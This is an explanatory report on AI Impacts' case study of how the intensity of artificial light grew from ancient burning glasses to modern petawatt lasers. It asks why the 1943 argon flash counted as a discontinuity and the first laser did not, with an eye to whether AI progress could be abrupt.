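# Early lasers and the intensity of artificial light: a case study in discontinuous progress

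## What the study measured and why

The most intense artificial light jumped far ahead of its earlier trend once between 424 BC and 2008. This happened in 1943 with the argon flash, a very short, bright flash made by driving an explosive shock through argon gas. The first lasers, from 1960, did not produce a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, but intensity grew much faster in the decades after them than it had before.

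This report presents the findings of AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020), one of 21 case studies in a project on sudden technological advances. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley founded it, according to Discover Magazine.

### Why an AI research group studied light

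People who think about advanced AI disagree on whether it will arrive through steady improvement or an abrupt leap. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two main reasons to expect a leap: an AI system might improve itself, or general intelligence might have a threshold beyond which ability rises sharply. The disagreement matters because a leap would be more likely than steady improvement to surprise people, to come sooner than they predicted and to shift power towards whoever made it.

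AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examines how often other technologies have advanced abruptly. This gives researchers a rough base rate for abrupt progress in AI, which they can then adjust using evidence about AI itself. The group counts an advance as a discontinuity if it arrives at least ten years earlier than the previous trend suggested, and as a large one if it arrives at least a hundred years early.

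Katja Grace led the wider project. Rick Korzekwa, who has a doctorate in physics and has worked in experimental optics, compiled the data on light. Many of the historical sources give no figure for intensity, so he often estimated it from other information in them. No second researcher checked those estimates.

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for images of abrupt graphs and offering bounties of $50 to $500 for good historical examples. It then chose those that looked likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the resulting set as heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. About a third of the 38 trends studied contained a large jump that also broke clearly from a well-established trend, and AI Impacts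 treats that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

### Intensity, power and brightness

Intensity is the power that light delivers to each unit of area, here in watts per square centimetre (W/cm²). Sunlight at the ground carries about 0.1 W/cm². Stony Brook University's *Lens "Mini" Experiment* uses this value, given as one kilowatt per square metre. At that intensity, a lens with an area of 100 cm² facing the sun collects 10 watts. If the lens focuses this light on one square centimetre of paper, the intensity there is 10 W/cm². If it focuses the same 10 watts on a tenth of a square centimetre, the intensity is 100 W/cm².

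The total quantity of light, which historians of lighting usually measure in lumens, is different from its intensity. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* defines lumens as a measure of all the light visible to the human eye. A hundred candles give a hundred times the lumens of one candle, but each flame is no more intense.

Intensity also differs from what a person would call brightness. Korzekwa counted light of all wavelengths, while the eye responds only to those between roughly 400 and 800 nanometres. AI Impacts gives the temperature of an argon flash as 25,000 K (kelvin, degrees above absolute zero). An object at that temperature radiates most strongly near 116 nanometres, far into the ultraviolet, so much of the flash is invisible.

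### How temperature limits intensity

Before the laser, strong light nearly always came from something hot. Physicists describe such sources by comparison with a blackbody, an ideal object that absorbs all the light falling on it and shines only because of its temperature. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square centimetre of a blackbody's surface radiates:

I = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻¹² W per cm² per K⁴. Because of the fourth power, an object at twice the temperature shines sixteen times as intensely. Magnesium burns at about 3,370 K, so T⁴ is about 1.29 × 10¹⁴, and multiplying by σ gives an intensity of about 730 W/cm².

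| Source | Temperature | Intensity at the surface | Compared with the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning magnesium | 3,370 K | about 730 W/cm² | about one-ninth |
| Surface of the sun | 5,770 K | about 6,300 W/cm² | 1 |
| Argon flash | 25,000 K | about 2.2 million W/cm² | about 350 times |

Real flames and gases radiate less than a blackbody at the same temperature, so these figures are upper limits. Korzekwa's data give a lower intensity for the argon flash, 600,000 W/cm², which corresponds to a blackbody at about 18,000 K.

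Even a very large lens cannot get round the limit by gathering more sunlight into one spot. If focused sunlight could heat a target above the temperature of the sun's surface, heat would flow unaided from a cooler body to a hotter one, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Ask Mathematician's *How do lenses that concentrate light not violate the second law* (2013) explains this more visually. Someone standing in the bright spot and looking back through the lens would see an enlarged sun. A better lens makes the sun fill more of the view, and the spot gets hotter. Once the sun fills the view in every direction, the spot can get no hotter, because it receives as much sunlight as it would just above the sun's surface.

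The same limit follows from how sunlight spreads out as it travels. *Concentration of sunlight to solar-surface levels using non-imaging optics* (Gleckman, O'Gallagher and Winston, 1989) gives its intensity as about 6.3 kW/cm² at the sun's surface and about 137 mW/cm² just above the Earth's atmosphere. The light has weakened by a factor of about 46,000, and a lens or mirror in air can at most reverse that loss.

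The limit has one small exception, when the focus lies inside a transparent material such as glass. The limit is then multiplied by the square of the refractive index (the factor by which the material slows light), according to an abstract in the digital library of SPIE, the optics society. An index of 1.53 raises it about 2.3-fold. Gleckman and colleagues concentrated sunlight 56,000-fold, more than any device could with its focus in air. *Achievement ultrahigh solar concentration*, which reports measurements on a concentrator that reached the same factor, gives an intensity of 4.4 kW/cm², or 68% of that at the sun's surface. The intensity was below the sun's, even though the factor exceeded the limit for air, because the atmosphere had already absorbed part of the light.

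### From the burning glass to the laser

The record begins with the burning glass, a lens that starts fires by focusing sunlight. Aristophanes mentions one in *The Clouds* (424 BC). Nobody knows how intense the light from these lenses was, so Korzekwa assumed the minimum needed to ignite plant material, 1.5 W/cm², or about fifteen times the intensity of ordinary sunlight.

How much focusing improved after that is uncertain. The Greek mathematician Diocles had invented the parabolic mirror around 200 BC, which Scientific American's *Extreme Light* calls the first ideal focusing optic. In the eleventh or twelfth century, craftsmen made the sophisticated rock-crystal lenses that archaeologists found in Viking graves on the Swedish island of Gotland. AI Impacts infers that people have long been able to focus sunlight to near the practical limit, which it estimates at about half the intensity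 of the source, or roughly 3,100 W/cm². That seems too high for early optics. *Achievement ultrahigh solar concentration* reported 4.4 kW/cm², nearly three times the previous record, so the previous record was only about 1,500 W/cm², and medieval lenses are unlikely to have reached twice that intensity.

The next source is magnesium, which Humphry Davy first isolated in 1808. It burns with a white light bright enough that early photographers used it, and like a candle flame it shines because it is hot. AI Impacts includes it as the first fuel it was confident outshone "crudely focused sunlight". A reader disputed this in the comments on *AI Impacts historic trends in technological progress*, a collection of the case studies on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader argued that a flame at 3,370 K has only a ninth of the sun's intensity and so would not beat a good magnifying glass. The arithmetic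 supports this objection, since the modern record of 1,500 W/cm² is twice what magnesium could give. Whether 1808 marks a new record therefore depends on how poor the lenses of the day were.

In an arc lamp, an electric current turns a gas into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma shines partly because it is hot and partly by luminescence, which is light that does not come from heat. The arc lamps of Davy's time burned in the open air and seem to have been no brighter than magnesium. By the mid-1930s engineers were enclosing the arc in glass tubes filled with chosen gases, and the mercury arc lamp of 1936 is the most intense source Korzekwa found before the argon flash.

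Korzekwa's figure for the mercury lamp is 13,200 W/cm², about twice the intensity at the surface of the sun. This is hard to reconcile with two other statements in the study. AI Impacts writes that the argon flash seems to have been the first source brighter than focused sunlight, but by this figure the mercury lamp had exceeded focused sunlight seven years earlier. The group also gives temperatures of around 4,000 to 5,000 K for arc lamps, and a blackbody at 5,000 K radiates only about 3,500 W/cm². It would have to be at nearly 7,000 K to radiate 13,200 W/cm². Perhaps the best lamps ran hotter than the general range, or luminescence made up the difference. The group did not study the history of arc lamps closely, and this is one of the less certain points in the data.

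The argon flash came out of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists needed to photograph implosions, in which explosives crush a metal core within millionths of a second, and ordinary lamps were too weak for such short exposures. They surrounded a high explosive with argon. The shock wave tears electrons from the argon atoms, and as the electrons rejoin them the gas gives off ultraviolet light. The surrounding argon absorbs that light and, because argon takes little energy to warm, its temperature rises to about 25,000 K. Making a material glow by putting a great deal of energy into it was an old method, and only the use of an explosive was new. AI Impacts found little improvement in blackbody sources in the sixty years that followed.

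The laser does not depend on heat to produce light. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Lasers* (2025) lists its usual parts: a pump, which supplies energy; a gain medium, the material that turns this energy into laser light; and a resonator, which encloses the medium. Theodore Maiman operated the first working laser in California in May 1960, using a flash lamp as the pump and a ruby rod with silvered surfaces as the medium.

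The pump lifts electrons in the medium into higher energy states, and they can linger in some of these states, according to the online digest 1440. If the pump works fast enough, more atoms end up in the higher state than in the lower one, which physicists call a population inversion. When a photon (a particle of light) of the right wavelength passes an atom in the higher state, it can make the atom drop to the lower state and release a second photon with the same wavelength, direction and phase. Albert Einstein proposed this process, called stimulated emission, in 1917. Two photons become four, four become eight, and mirrors at the ends of the medium reflect the light back through it to stimulate more emission.

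Heating alone cannot produce a population inversion, because a material in equilibrium has more atoms in the lower state than in the higher one at any temperature. Laser light therefore has no temperature in the sense that sunlight has, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law does not limit its intensity. A hot surface radiates in all directions, but a laser beam travels in one, so a lens can focus nearly all of it onto a very small spot. One watt of laser light on a spot ten micrometres across has an intensity of about 1.3 million W/cm². A lens in air cannot focus a watt of sunlight onto a spot narrower than about 140 micrometres, which limits its intensity to the 6,300 W/cm² found at the sun's surface.

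### The choice of peak intensity

The effect of light on matter depends on its intensity. A laser cuts metal by delivering energy to a small patch faster than the heat can spread away. Physicists also need high intensity to make plasmas with light, and photographing explosions requires a lot of light in a very short time. Intensity is also useful for historical comparison, because it can be measured in watts per square centimetre for both a Greek lens and a modern laser.

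Hardly anyone was trying to maximise the intensity of light before 1960, although the idea of light as a weapon was old. In legend, Archimedes used it to burn the Roman fleet. H. G. Wells gave his Martians a heat ray, and the National Academies credit him with making the first case for high-intensity laser science. Photographers wanted flashes that were safe, short and easy to repeat. During the Second World War, the American military wanted to light up aircraft and bombing targets at night, which takes a large quantity of light spread over a wide area. Even the argon flash was designed for high power, and AI Impacts judges that its intensity rose as a side effect, since nobody needed to focus the light on a small spot as long as enough of it reached the camera.

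The laser's inventors were not trying to increase the intensity of light either. Most of the work that led to the laser concerned atomic physics. Charles Townes, one of the physicists behind the invention, later asked why it had not come by 1930, when some people already understood all the necessary physics. The editors of *Physical Review Letters* turned down Maiman's report of the first working laser, and one early description of the device was "a solution in search of a problem". Engineers have since found many uses for it, but intensity is still not a standard entry in lists of its properties. Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists five measures of a laser beam, which are energy, average power, peak power, pulse length and wavelength. Peak power is the closest of these to intensity.

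When AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends, it classed light intensity as "technical" because it is a basic physical parameter, not a product or an industry. It also classed it as a "feature", meaning a desirable quality that is not close to being the overall purpose of most work in the area. Pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day, by contrast, counts as a proxy for performance, because cleaning cotton is roughly what a cotton gin is for. A comparable measure for lighting might be the price of a lumen, which mattered to far more people than peak intensity did.

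The distinction matters because three of the project's eight technical features, including light intensity, had at least one large discontinuity, while none of the six trends in product performance did. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* raises as an open question whether jumps come more easily in quantities that few people are working to improve. These results fit that suspicion, though the set of trends is small and hand-picked.

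## How the study sized the jumps: the argon flash counted, the laser did not

AI Impacts measures a jump in years. It asks how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress, then subtracts the time that actually passed. AI Impacts describes the procedure in words. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it amounts to this formula:

D = ln(V₂ / V₁) / g − (t₂ − t₁)

D is the size of the jump in years, V₂ is the new record, set in year t₂, and V₁ is the previous record, set in year t₁. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, and g is the past yearly growth rate:

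g = ln(V₁ / V₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

V₀ is the first record in the trend, set in year t₀. AI Impacts calculates the growth rate from only the first and last points of the earlier trend, rather than fitting a line through all the data.

For a linear trend, the researchers divide the size of the increase by the average yearly increase, then subtract the number of years the increase took. AI Impacts gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of growth at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years leaves a jump of 95 years.

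Discontinuities of less than 100 years count as moderate. The formula subtracts the time that passed, so a long standstill followed by a leap back to the trend does not count as a jump.

The formula requires the researcher to choose the shape of the earlier trend and its starting year. AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. It normally keeps the same starting year until two records in a row are far ahead of the trend, then starts a new, faster trend. In the study of light, this rule affects the laser's result more than any measurement does.

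### The argon flash

The calculation for 1943 uses three intensities: 1.5 W/cm² for the burning glass of 424 BC, 13,200 W/cm² for the mercury arc lamp and 600,000 W/cm² for the argon flash.

The arc lamp was 8,800 times as intense as the burning glass, and ln(8,800) is 9.08. Dividing that by the 2,367 years between them gives a growth rate of 0.00384, or about 0.38% a year. The flash was about 45 times as intense as the arc lamp, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.82. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 3.82 / 0.00384 = 995 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was 42% as large as the progress of the previous 2,367 years.

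The 995-year figure does not subtract the time between the arc lamp's record and the argon flash. The project seems to have dated both to 1943 in its calculation, although the study dates the arc lamp's record to 1936. Using 1936 raises the growth rate very slightly and means subtracting seven years, which together reduce the figure to about 985 years.

The choice of an exponential trend affects the result far more. A straight line from the burning glass to the arc lamp rises by about 5.6 W/cm² a year, and at that pace the flash represents about 105,000 years of progress. The project also combined the two trends, giving the exponential one 90% of the weight and the linear one 10%, and got about 11,400 years with an ordinary weighted average and 1,600 years with a geometric one. Its published result uses the exponential trend alone, which gives a smaller number than any of these.

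AI Impacts did not test any record before 1943 for a jump, because it considered the earlier data too incomplete to distinguish sudden from gradual progress. This left out the arc lamp. AI Impacts acknowledges that the lamp would be a large discontinuity if nothing had improved since magnesium in 1808. With magnesium at its upper limit of 730 W/cm², the same formula gives the lamp a jump of about 900 years, nearly as large as that of the flash. But AI Impacts had the impression that arc lamps improved gradually over the intervening 128 years.

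### Why the first laser did not count

By 1943, two records in a row, the arc lamp and the flash, had far exceeded the ancient trend, so AI Impacts started a new trend at the arc lamp of 1936 and judged later records against that. The flash looks sudden because it was measured against the slow trend ending at the arc lamp, while the laser looks ordinary because it was measured against the faster trend that starts there. The new trend treats the 45-fold increase from the arc lamp to the flash, which had counted as about 1,000 years of progress, as seven years of normal growth.

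Growth of that size in seven years is about 72% a year. If no source set a record in the 17 years between the flash and the first laser, the new trend implies an intensity of about 6.4 billion W/cm² by 1960, more than 10,000 times that of the flash. To count as a discontinuity, the laser had to be ten years ahead of that trend, which means an intensity of about 1.5 trillion W/cm².

The trend from 424 BC to the flash grows by only about 0.55% a year. Without the reset, a laser just 16% more intense than the flash would therefore have been ten years ahead of that trend. The table compares the two trends, using a hypothetical laser 100 times as intense as the flash.

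| | Trend from 424 BC | Trend from 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | about 0.55% | about 72% |
| Intensity implied for 1960 | about 660,000 W/cm² | about 6.4 billion W/cm² |
| Intensity needed for a ten-year jump | about 695,000 W/cm² | about 1.5 trillion W/cm² |
| Hypothetical laser at 60 million W/cm² | about 830 years ahead | about 9 years behind |

So the same device could be a large discontinuity or slightly overdue, depending on which trend a researcher chooses. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, lists the laser among inventions whose calculated jump shrank or vanished because of rapid progress just beforehand. For light, that progress came from the electrical discharge lamps of the 1930s and the argon flash.

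AI Impacts' write-up does not give the first laser's intensity, but two of its figures allow a crude estimate. It puts the best modern lasers at 10¹⁶ times the intensity of the flash, and it says that intensity doubled about once a year over the roughly five decades after the first laser. Fifty doublings multiply intensity by about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so the first laser would have been about nine times as intense as the flash. That is about 380 years ahead of the old trend and 13 years behind the new one. The estimate is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the doubling time was 10% longer, the first laser was about 200 times as intense as the flash, and if it was 10% shorter, the laser was less intense than the flash. Even 200 times is far below the new trend.

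Resetting the trend makes sense because, on the old trend, every doubling of intensity counts as about 127 years of progress, so steady, rapid improvement in lasers would show up as a long series of large discontinuities. Someone who had seen both the arc lamp and the argon flash might also reasonably have expected faster progress than in the Middle Ages.

But the new trend rests on two points seven years apart, and nobody in 1943 had much reason to expect 72% growth to continue for another 17 years. The trend is also very sensitive to dates, and AI Impacts did not establish when bright mercury lamps first became available. If a lamp of 13,200 W/cm² already existed in 1926, the new trend grows by about 25% a year and the laser needed only about 260 million W/cm² to count. A record between the flash and the laser would lower the threshold further. If a lamp had barely outshone the flash in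 1955, growth from 1936 would average about 22% a year, and about 12 million W/cm² would have been enough.

Such a record might also explain an oddity in the study. AI Impacts reset the trend a second time in 1961, saying that two more points had again far surpassed it, and measured later progress from the 1960 laser. But a laser nine times as intense as the flash would not have surpassed a trend growing at 72% a year. Either the first laser was much more intense than the crude estimate suggests, or AI Impacts used a slower trend. A record can be far above a fast trend without counting as a discontinuity, since ten years of growth at 72% multiplies intensity by about 230.

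The finding that the laser was not a discontinuity is therefore weaker than it sounds. It means only that the laser was less than ten years ahead of a very steep trend that AI Impacts drew through very few points. The laser may still have been far from what a longer view of the history would have led people to expect.

### How firm the 1943 figure is

The result for the flash is much less fragile. The flash would still count as a large discontinuity even if the data contained big errors, although the exact size of the jump would change. The table shows how the size of the jump changes when one part of the calculation changes.

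| Calculation | Size of the 1943 jump |
|---|---|
| As AI Impacts did it | 995 years |
| Arc lamp dated to 1936 | about 985 years |
| Flash at 2.2 million W/cm² | about 1,300 years |
| Arc lamp at 3,500 W/cm² | about 1,600 years |
| Burning glass at 15 W/cm² | about 1,300 years |
| Growth rate from a fitted line | about 1,100 years |
| Exponential trend starting in 1808 | about 160 years |
| Linear trend from 424 BC | about 105,000 years |

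The alternative value for the flash is the blackbody limit at 25,000 K, and the alternative for the arc lamp is the limit at 5,000 K. A weaker lamp makes the jump larger because it lowers the past growth rate and widens the gap to the flash. On the ancient trend, the jump would fall below 100 years only if the flash were weaker than about 20,000 W/cm², a thirtieth of the recorded value.

Errors in the oldest figure probably also make the published result too small. If the burning glasses of 424 BC were stronger than the assumed minimum, progress over the following centuries was slower, and the flash was further ahead of the trend. AI Impacts therefore considers its result a low estimate, unless progress was already speeding up before 1943 in ways it found no record of.

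That exception matters because the project's own account suggests that progress had sped up. Korzekwa describes progress in intense light as more or less nonexistent for centuries before 1800 and fairly slow from then until the 1930s. If the comparison trend starts with magnesium in 1808, at 730 W/cm², intensity grew by about 2.3% a year up to the arc lamp of 1936. The flash was only about 160 years ahead of that trend, which would still be a large discontinuity but a much smaller one than the headline figure suggests. AI Impacts' rule supports using the longer trend, because it requires two surprising records before a reset and the arc lamp was only the first.

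A reader objected that magnesium could not outshine well-focused sunlight. The published figure of 995 years would be the same either way, because it depends only on the trend's two end points and magnesium lies between them. The objection matters only for the alternative estimate of 160 years, which starts the trend at magnesium. If good lenses in 1808 could already produce 1,500 W/cm², growth up to 1936 was even slower, and the flash was about 220 years early instead of 160.

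It is also uncertain when artificial light first became more intense than focused sunlight. The study credited the argon flash, but two years later Korzekwa credited arc lamps, which were used in searchlights in the Second World War. Korzekwa's account fits the recorded intensity of the mercury lamp better. It also means that the first technology to pass the old limit was one whose history the project had not studied closely. The flash may have been the second step of an acceleration already under way, and the size of the first step is unknown.

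AI Impacts also classes a discontinuity as robust if a researcher judges that it departs clearly from an established trend. Noisy or sparse data can produce a jump of a very large number of years that doesn't meet this standard, because many different lines would fit the earlier points about equally well.

In AI Impacts' summary of April 2020, Katja Grace judged that the argon flash was not a robust jump. The trend was short or sparse, with only four points over more than 2,300 years, and the jump was surprising but not relative to any clear trend. She wrote that she had corrected enough errors across the whole project to be sure more remained, although she expected the broad picture to hold. The study of light, last updated ten days after her summary, still presents the flash as a jump of roughly 1,000 years and does not mention her judgement.

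Her judgement seems right. A 45-fold increase within seven years was abrupt by the standards of earlier lighting, and no plausible correction to the flash's intensity changes that. But the number of years of progress assigned to it mostly reflects how slowly intensity grew between ancient Greece and the 1930s, the period with the least data.

AI Impacts thinks that an outsider at the time could hardly have predicted the argon flash, since explosives, arc lamps and flash tubes all reached only about 4,000 to 5,000 K. Going from 5,000 K to 25,000 K multiplies the intensity of a blackbody by 625. A specialist might have been less surprised. Film-makers and explosives engineers were already publishing papers in the 1910s and 1920s on the need for short, bright flashes, and the technique may have been possible well before the Manhattan Project needed it.

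## What the first lasers changed: the rate of progress

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser at the Hughes Research Laboratory in May 1960. According to Korzekwa, its spot was too dim to photograph for publication. This doesn't show how intense the light was, because a photograph depends on the total quantity of light. Within 25 years, lasers of ordinary laboratory size produced light more than a hundred million times as intense as that of the argon flash.

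### Maiman's laser and its reception

Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had already published a blueprint for such a device. Their paper reached *Physical Review* in August 1958, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Groundbreaking inventions in laser physics* (2018), and several groups then raced to build the device. Few people in the race expected the winning design to work. Korzekwa links Maiman's success to his simpler aim, since his rivals were pursuing designs that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right.

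Townes, in an account quoted by AI Impacts, gives two explanations for why *Physical Review Letters* turned down Maiman's report. Some people blamed an announcement that the *Physical Review* had received too many papers on masers, the laser's longer-wavelength predecessors, and would reject any more. Simon Pasternack, the editor who rejected the report, said that Maiman had just published an article on exciting ruby with light and that the new work looked like more of the same.

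A laser built by 1930, which Townes thought possible, would have come before both the mercury lamp and the argon flash, and would probably have counted as a large discontinuity. After the first laser was actually built, surgeons performed successful laser eye surgery within 18 months, and laser rangefinders followed a few years later.

### How fast intensity grew

AI Impacts estimates that intensity grew by an average of around 190% a year between 1943 and 2008. Grace (2020), a summary of the whole project, gives 90%. The 190% figure cannot be right, because at that rate intensity would multiply by 2.9 every year, or by about 10³⁰ over 65 years, far more than the factor of 10¹⁶ that AI Impacts gives for the increase from the argon flash to the best lasers.

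The most intense laser light on record in 2008 was 2 × 10²² W/cm², from the HERCULES laser at the University of Michigan, according to *Extremely high-intensity laser interactions with fundamental quantum systems* (2011). The table shows the intensity each growth rate would give, starting from the flash's 600,000 W/cm².

| Growth per year | Increase over 65 years | Implied intensity in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
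| 190% | about 10³⁰ times | 7 × 10³⁵ W/cm² |
| 90% | about 10¹⁸ times | 8 × 10²³ W/cm² |
| 80% | about 3 × 10¹⁶ times | 2 × 10²² W/cm² |
| 76% | 10¹⁶ times | 6 × 10²¹ W/cm² |

Most likely someone calculated an annual growth factor of 1.9, which means growth of 90%, and wrote it down as 190%. Going from the mercury lamp's 13,200 W/cm² to the HERCULES record in 65 years requires growth of almost exactly 90% a year, and the project seems to have dated the lamp to 1943 in its calculations. Starting from the flash instead gives 80%, which is the better figure for the period after 1943.

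The correction does not change the main finding. Light intensity doubled about every 180 years up to the mercury lamp and about every 14 months between 1943 and 2008.

A second disagreement concerns the early laser years. AI Impacts gives an average doubling time of four months for the first fifteen years after the laser. Korzekwa, writing two years later, gives six months for "over 15 years". Over fifteen years, doubling every four months gives 45 doublings and multiplies intensity by 3.5 × 10¹³, while doubling every six months gives 30 doublings and multiplies it by about 10⁹.

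Published laser intensities favour a doubling time of six months over one of four. *Extreme Light Physics and Application*, Mourou's Nobel lecture (2018), puts the maximum for lasers of reasonable size before 1985 at about 10¹⁴ W/cm². If the first laser only matched the argon flash, six-month doublings lead to 6 × 10¹⁴ W/cm² by 1975, and the few much larger lasers of the time could account for the difference. Four-month doublings lead to 2 × 10¹⁹ W/cm², 200,000 times Mourou's figure. At that rate, the first laser would have had to start at about 3 W/cm², twice the intensity of an ancient burning glass, to reach 10¹⁴ W/cm² by 1975.

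The four-month doubling time also conflicts with AI Impacts' own estimate of about 50 doublings over five decades. Doubling every four months for the first fifteen years would account for 45 of them, leaving about five, or a 32-fold increase, for the next thirty-five years. But Mourou credits a single technique introduced in 1985 with raising intensity by a factor of 10⁵ to 10⁶.

### How laser pulses became more intense

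The intensity of a laser pulse depends on three quantities:

I = E / (τA)

The intensity of a pulse is E/(τA), where E is its energy, τ is its duration and A is the area of the spot. One joule delivered in a microsecond (a millionth of a second) gives a power of a million watts. The same joule delivered in a picosecond (a millionth of a microsecond) gives a million million watts, or a terawatt. Engineers therefore raised intensity mainly by making pulses shorter.

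The first lasers ran freely and gave pulses lasting microseconds. Q-switching shortened these to nanoseconds, or thousandths of a microsecond. A shutter stops light from bouncing between the laser's mirrors while the pump fills the medium with energy, and when the shutter opens, the energy comes out in one burst. Mode-locking shortened pulses further. A laser can produce many slightly different wavelengths at once, and mode-locking keeps their waves in step, so that they add up to a very short pulse and cancel out the rest of the time. Engineers had reached picoseconds by the mid-1960s, according to Physics Today's *Half of Nobel Prize in Physics honors the inventors of chirped pulse amplification* (2018).

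Lasers then became powerful enough to damage themselves. At tens of gigawatts (billions of watts) per square centimetre, light can break down the medium that amplifies it, much as lightning breaks down air. Even below that level, intense light changes the refractive index of the material it crosses, so the beam focuses itself and splits into damaging filaments. Widening the beam lowers its intensity, but the resulting machines were huge and expensive, and some could fire only a few shots a day.

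The Nobel Committee's chart of peak intensity by year shows a steep rise in the 1960s, then only small gains for more than a decade. Mourou's chart has a similar plateau. A fifteen-year average hides this change in pace. If ordinary lasers came close to 10¹⁴ W/cm² by 1970, their intensity doubled about every four and a half months from 1960. AI Impacts' doubling time of four months may therefore be about right for the 1960s alone.

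Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou, at the University of Rochester, found a way past the damage limit in 1985. Their method, chirped pulse amplification, has three steps:

1. Stretch a short pulse to thousands of times its length, which lowers its power by the same factor.
2. Amplify the stretched pulse, which is now too weak to harm the amplifier.
3. Compress the pulse to roughly its original length, outside the amplifier.

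Stretching works because a short pulse contains many wavelengths. In the first experiment, an optical fibre let the red part of the pulse travel faster than the blue part, which spread the pulse over about 300 picoseconds. After amplification, a pair of diffraction gratings (finely ruled surfaces that send each wavelength in a different direction) brought the colours back together into a 2-picosecond pulse with an energy of one millijoule.

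That pulse had a peak power of about half a gigawatt. Mourou puts the limit for earlier lasers of reasonable size at around one gigawatt, so the first demonstration probably did not set a record. Like Maiman's laser, it mattered because it could be improved so much. The fibre and the gratings did not quite match, and the compressed pulse had unwanted smaller pulses before and after it. In 1987 the Rochester group found a grating arrangement that stretched pulses in a way the compressor could exactly reverse. A tabletop laser reached a terawatt soon afterwards, and a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory demonstrated a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) about ten years after that.

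The Nobel Committee calls the change a "giant leap", and Tajima and Mourou, in *Zettawatt-Exawatt Lasers and Their Applications in Ultrastrong-Field Physics*, describe a jump of three to four orders of magnitude in the power of tabletop lasers. On AI Impacts' measure, the jump was probably smaller than these descriptions suggest. If intensity rose from the level of the flash in 1960 to 10¹⁴ W/cm² in 1985, it more than doubled every year on average, and a thousandfold increase represented about nine years of progress. Power rose from a gigawatt to a terawatt in around four years, about five years ahead of that trend. A ten-thousandfold increase in the same time would have been about eight years ahead.

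Measuring against the plateau gives a different result. If intensity grew only tenfold between 1970 and 1985, a thousandfold increase would equal 45 years of progress at that rate, and achieving it in four years would be a moderate discontinuity. A laser physicist in 1984 might well have expected the slow trend to continue. But the plateau occurred in affordable lasers, while AI Impacts tracked the most intense light from any source and found no jump after 1943 equal to more than ten years of progress.

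Q-switching shortened pulses about a thousandfold, but it is harder to judge because there was hardly any laser trend to compare it with so soon after the first laser. AI Impacts also points out that laboratories sometimes increase a new source's intensity gradually, so what looks like a sudden jump in the published record may have been a fast but smooth rise.

### Records since 2008

The most intense laser light yet measured came from the Center for Relativistic Laser Science in Gwangju, South Korea. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Realization of laser intensity over 10²³ W/cm²*, reported an average of 1.1 × 10²³ W/cm² over 80 consecutive shots and a maximum of 1.4 × 10²³ W/cm². Each pulse carried about 56 joules and lasted about 20 femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second), giving a peak power of 2.7 petawatts. Mirrors that change shape corrected distortions in the beam, and a curved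 mirror focused it to a spot 1.1 micrometres wide.

No instrument survives in a focus that intense, so Yoon and colleagues calculated the intensity from the energy, duration and spot size. They measured the spot after weakening the beam by a factor of 20 million. *Fast electrons and high energy photons produced in strong-field ionization of atoms* (2026) reports that ways to measure such fields directly are still in high demand.

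Optica's *Researchers Produce Laser Pulses with Record-Breaking Intensity* (2021) puts the 2021 result at ten times the intensity a University of Michigan team reported in 2004. Compared with the earlier figures, progress had slowed sharply.

| Period | Rise in intensity (W/cm²) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1943–1985 | 6 × 10⁵ to about 10¹⁴ | about 18 months |
| 1985–2004 | about 10¹⁴ to about 10²² | about 9 months |
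| 2004–2008 | about 10²² to 2 × 10²² | about 4 years |
| 2008–2021 | 2 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ | about 5 years |

The value for 1985 leaves out the largest lasers of the time, so the first two doubling times are rough, but the slowdown is far too large to be a result of that omission. If intensity had kept doubling every year after 2008, it would have passed 5 × 10²⁷ W/cm² by 2026, nearly 50,000 times the Korean record. The fast growth lasted about four decades from the first laser, with a pause in the middle, and ended before the last of AI Impacts' data.

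No laser has clearly beaten the Korean result. Guinness World Records' *Highest intensity laser beam* lists it as the record. Danson, Gizzi and Hillier (2026), in *High Power Laser Science and Engineering Editorial*, report that a new 3-petawatt beamline in Shanghai reaches about the same intensity, 10²³ W/cm². If the record still stands in late 2026, the doubling time since 2008 has lengthened to more than seven years.

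An Oxford-led team may have matched it by another method. The team fired the Gemini laser in Britain at a glass target, which turned into a plasma that acted as a fast-moving mirror and reflected light at much shorter wavelengths, which can be focused to a smaller spot. Physics Today's *Relativistic plasma could boost intensity of petawatt laser* (2026) gives the intensity of the resulting ultraviolet light as 10²¹ W/cm², and reports 10²³ W/cm² only in simulations. Robin Timmis, who led the work, told Dumé (2026), in *‘Einstein’s flying mirror’ technique opens a path towards extreme light intensities*, that the team could not measure the higher value directly. X-ray lasers have reached lower intensities. 刘 (2026), in *阿秒硬X射线脉冲强度纪录刷新*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports a record of just over 10²⁰ W/cm² for extremely short X-ray pulses.

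Most of the easy gains in intensity are gone. The Korean laser's focal spot was already close to 0.9 micrometres, the smallest possible with that wavelength and those optics, so perfect focusing would raise the intensity by only about half. Further gains at the same wavelength have to come mainly from more power, which requires larger machines. More power is not enough by itself, as a 10-petawatt laser has operated in Romania since 2020 without taking the intensity record.

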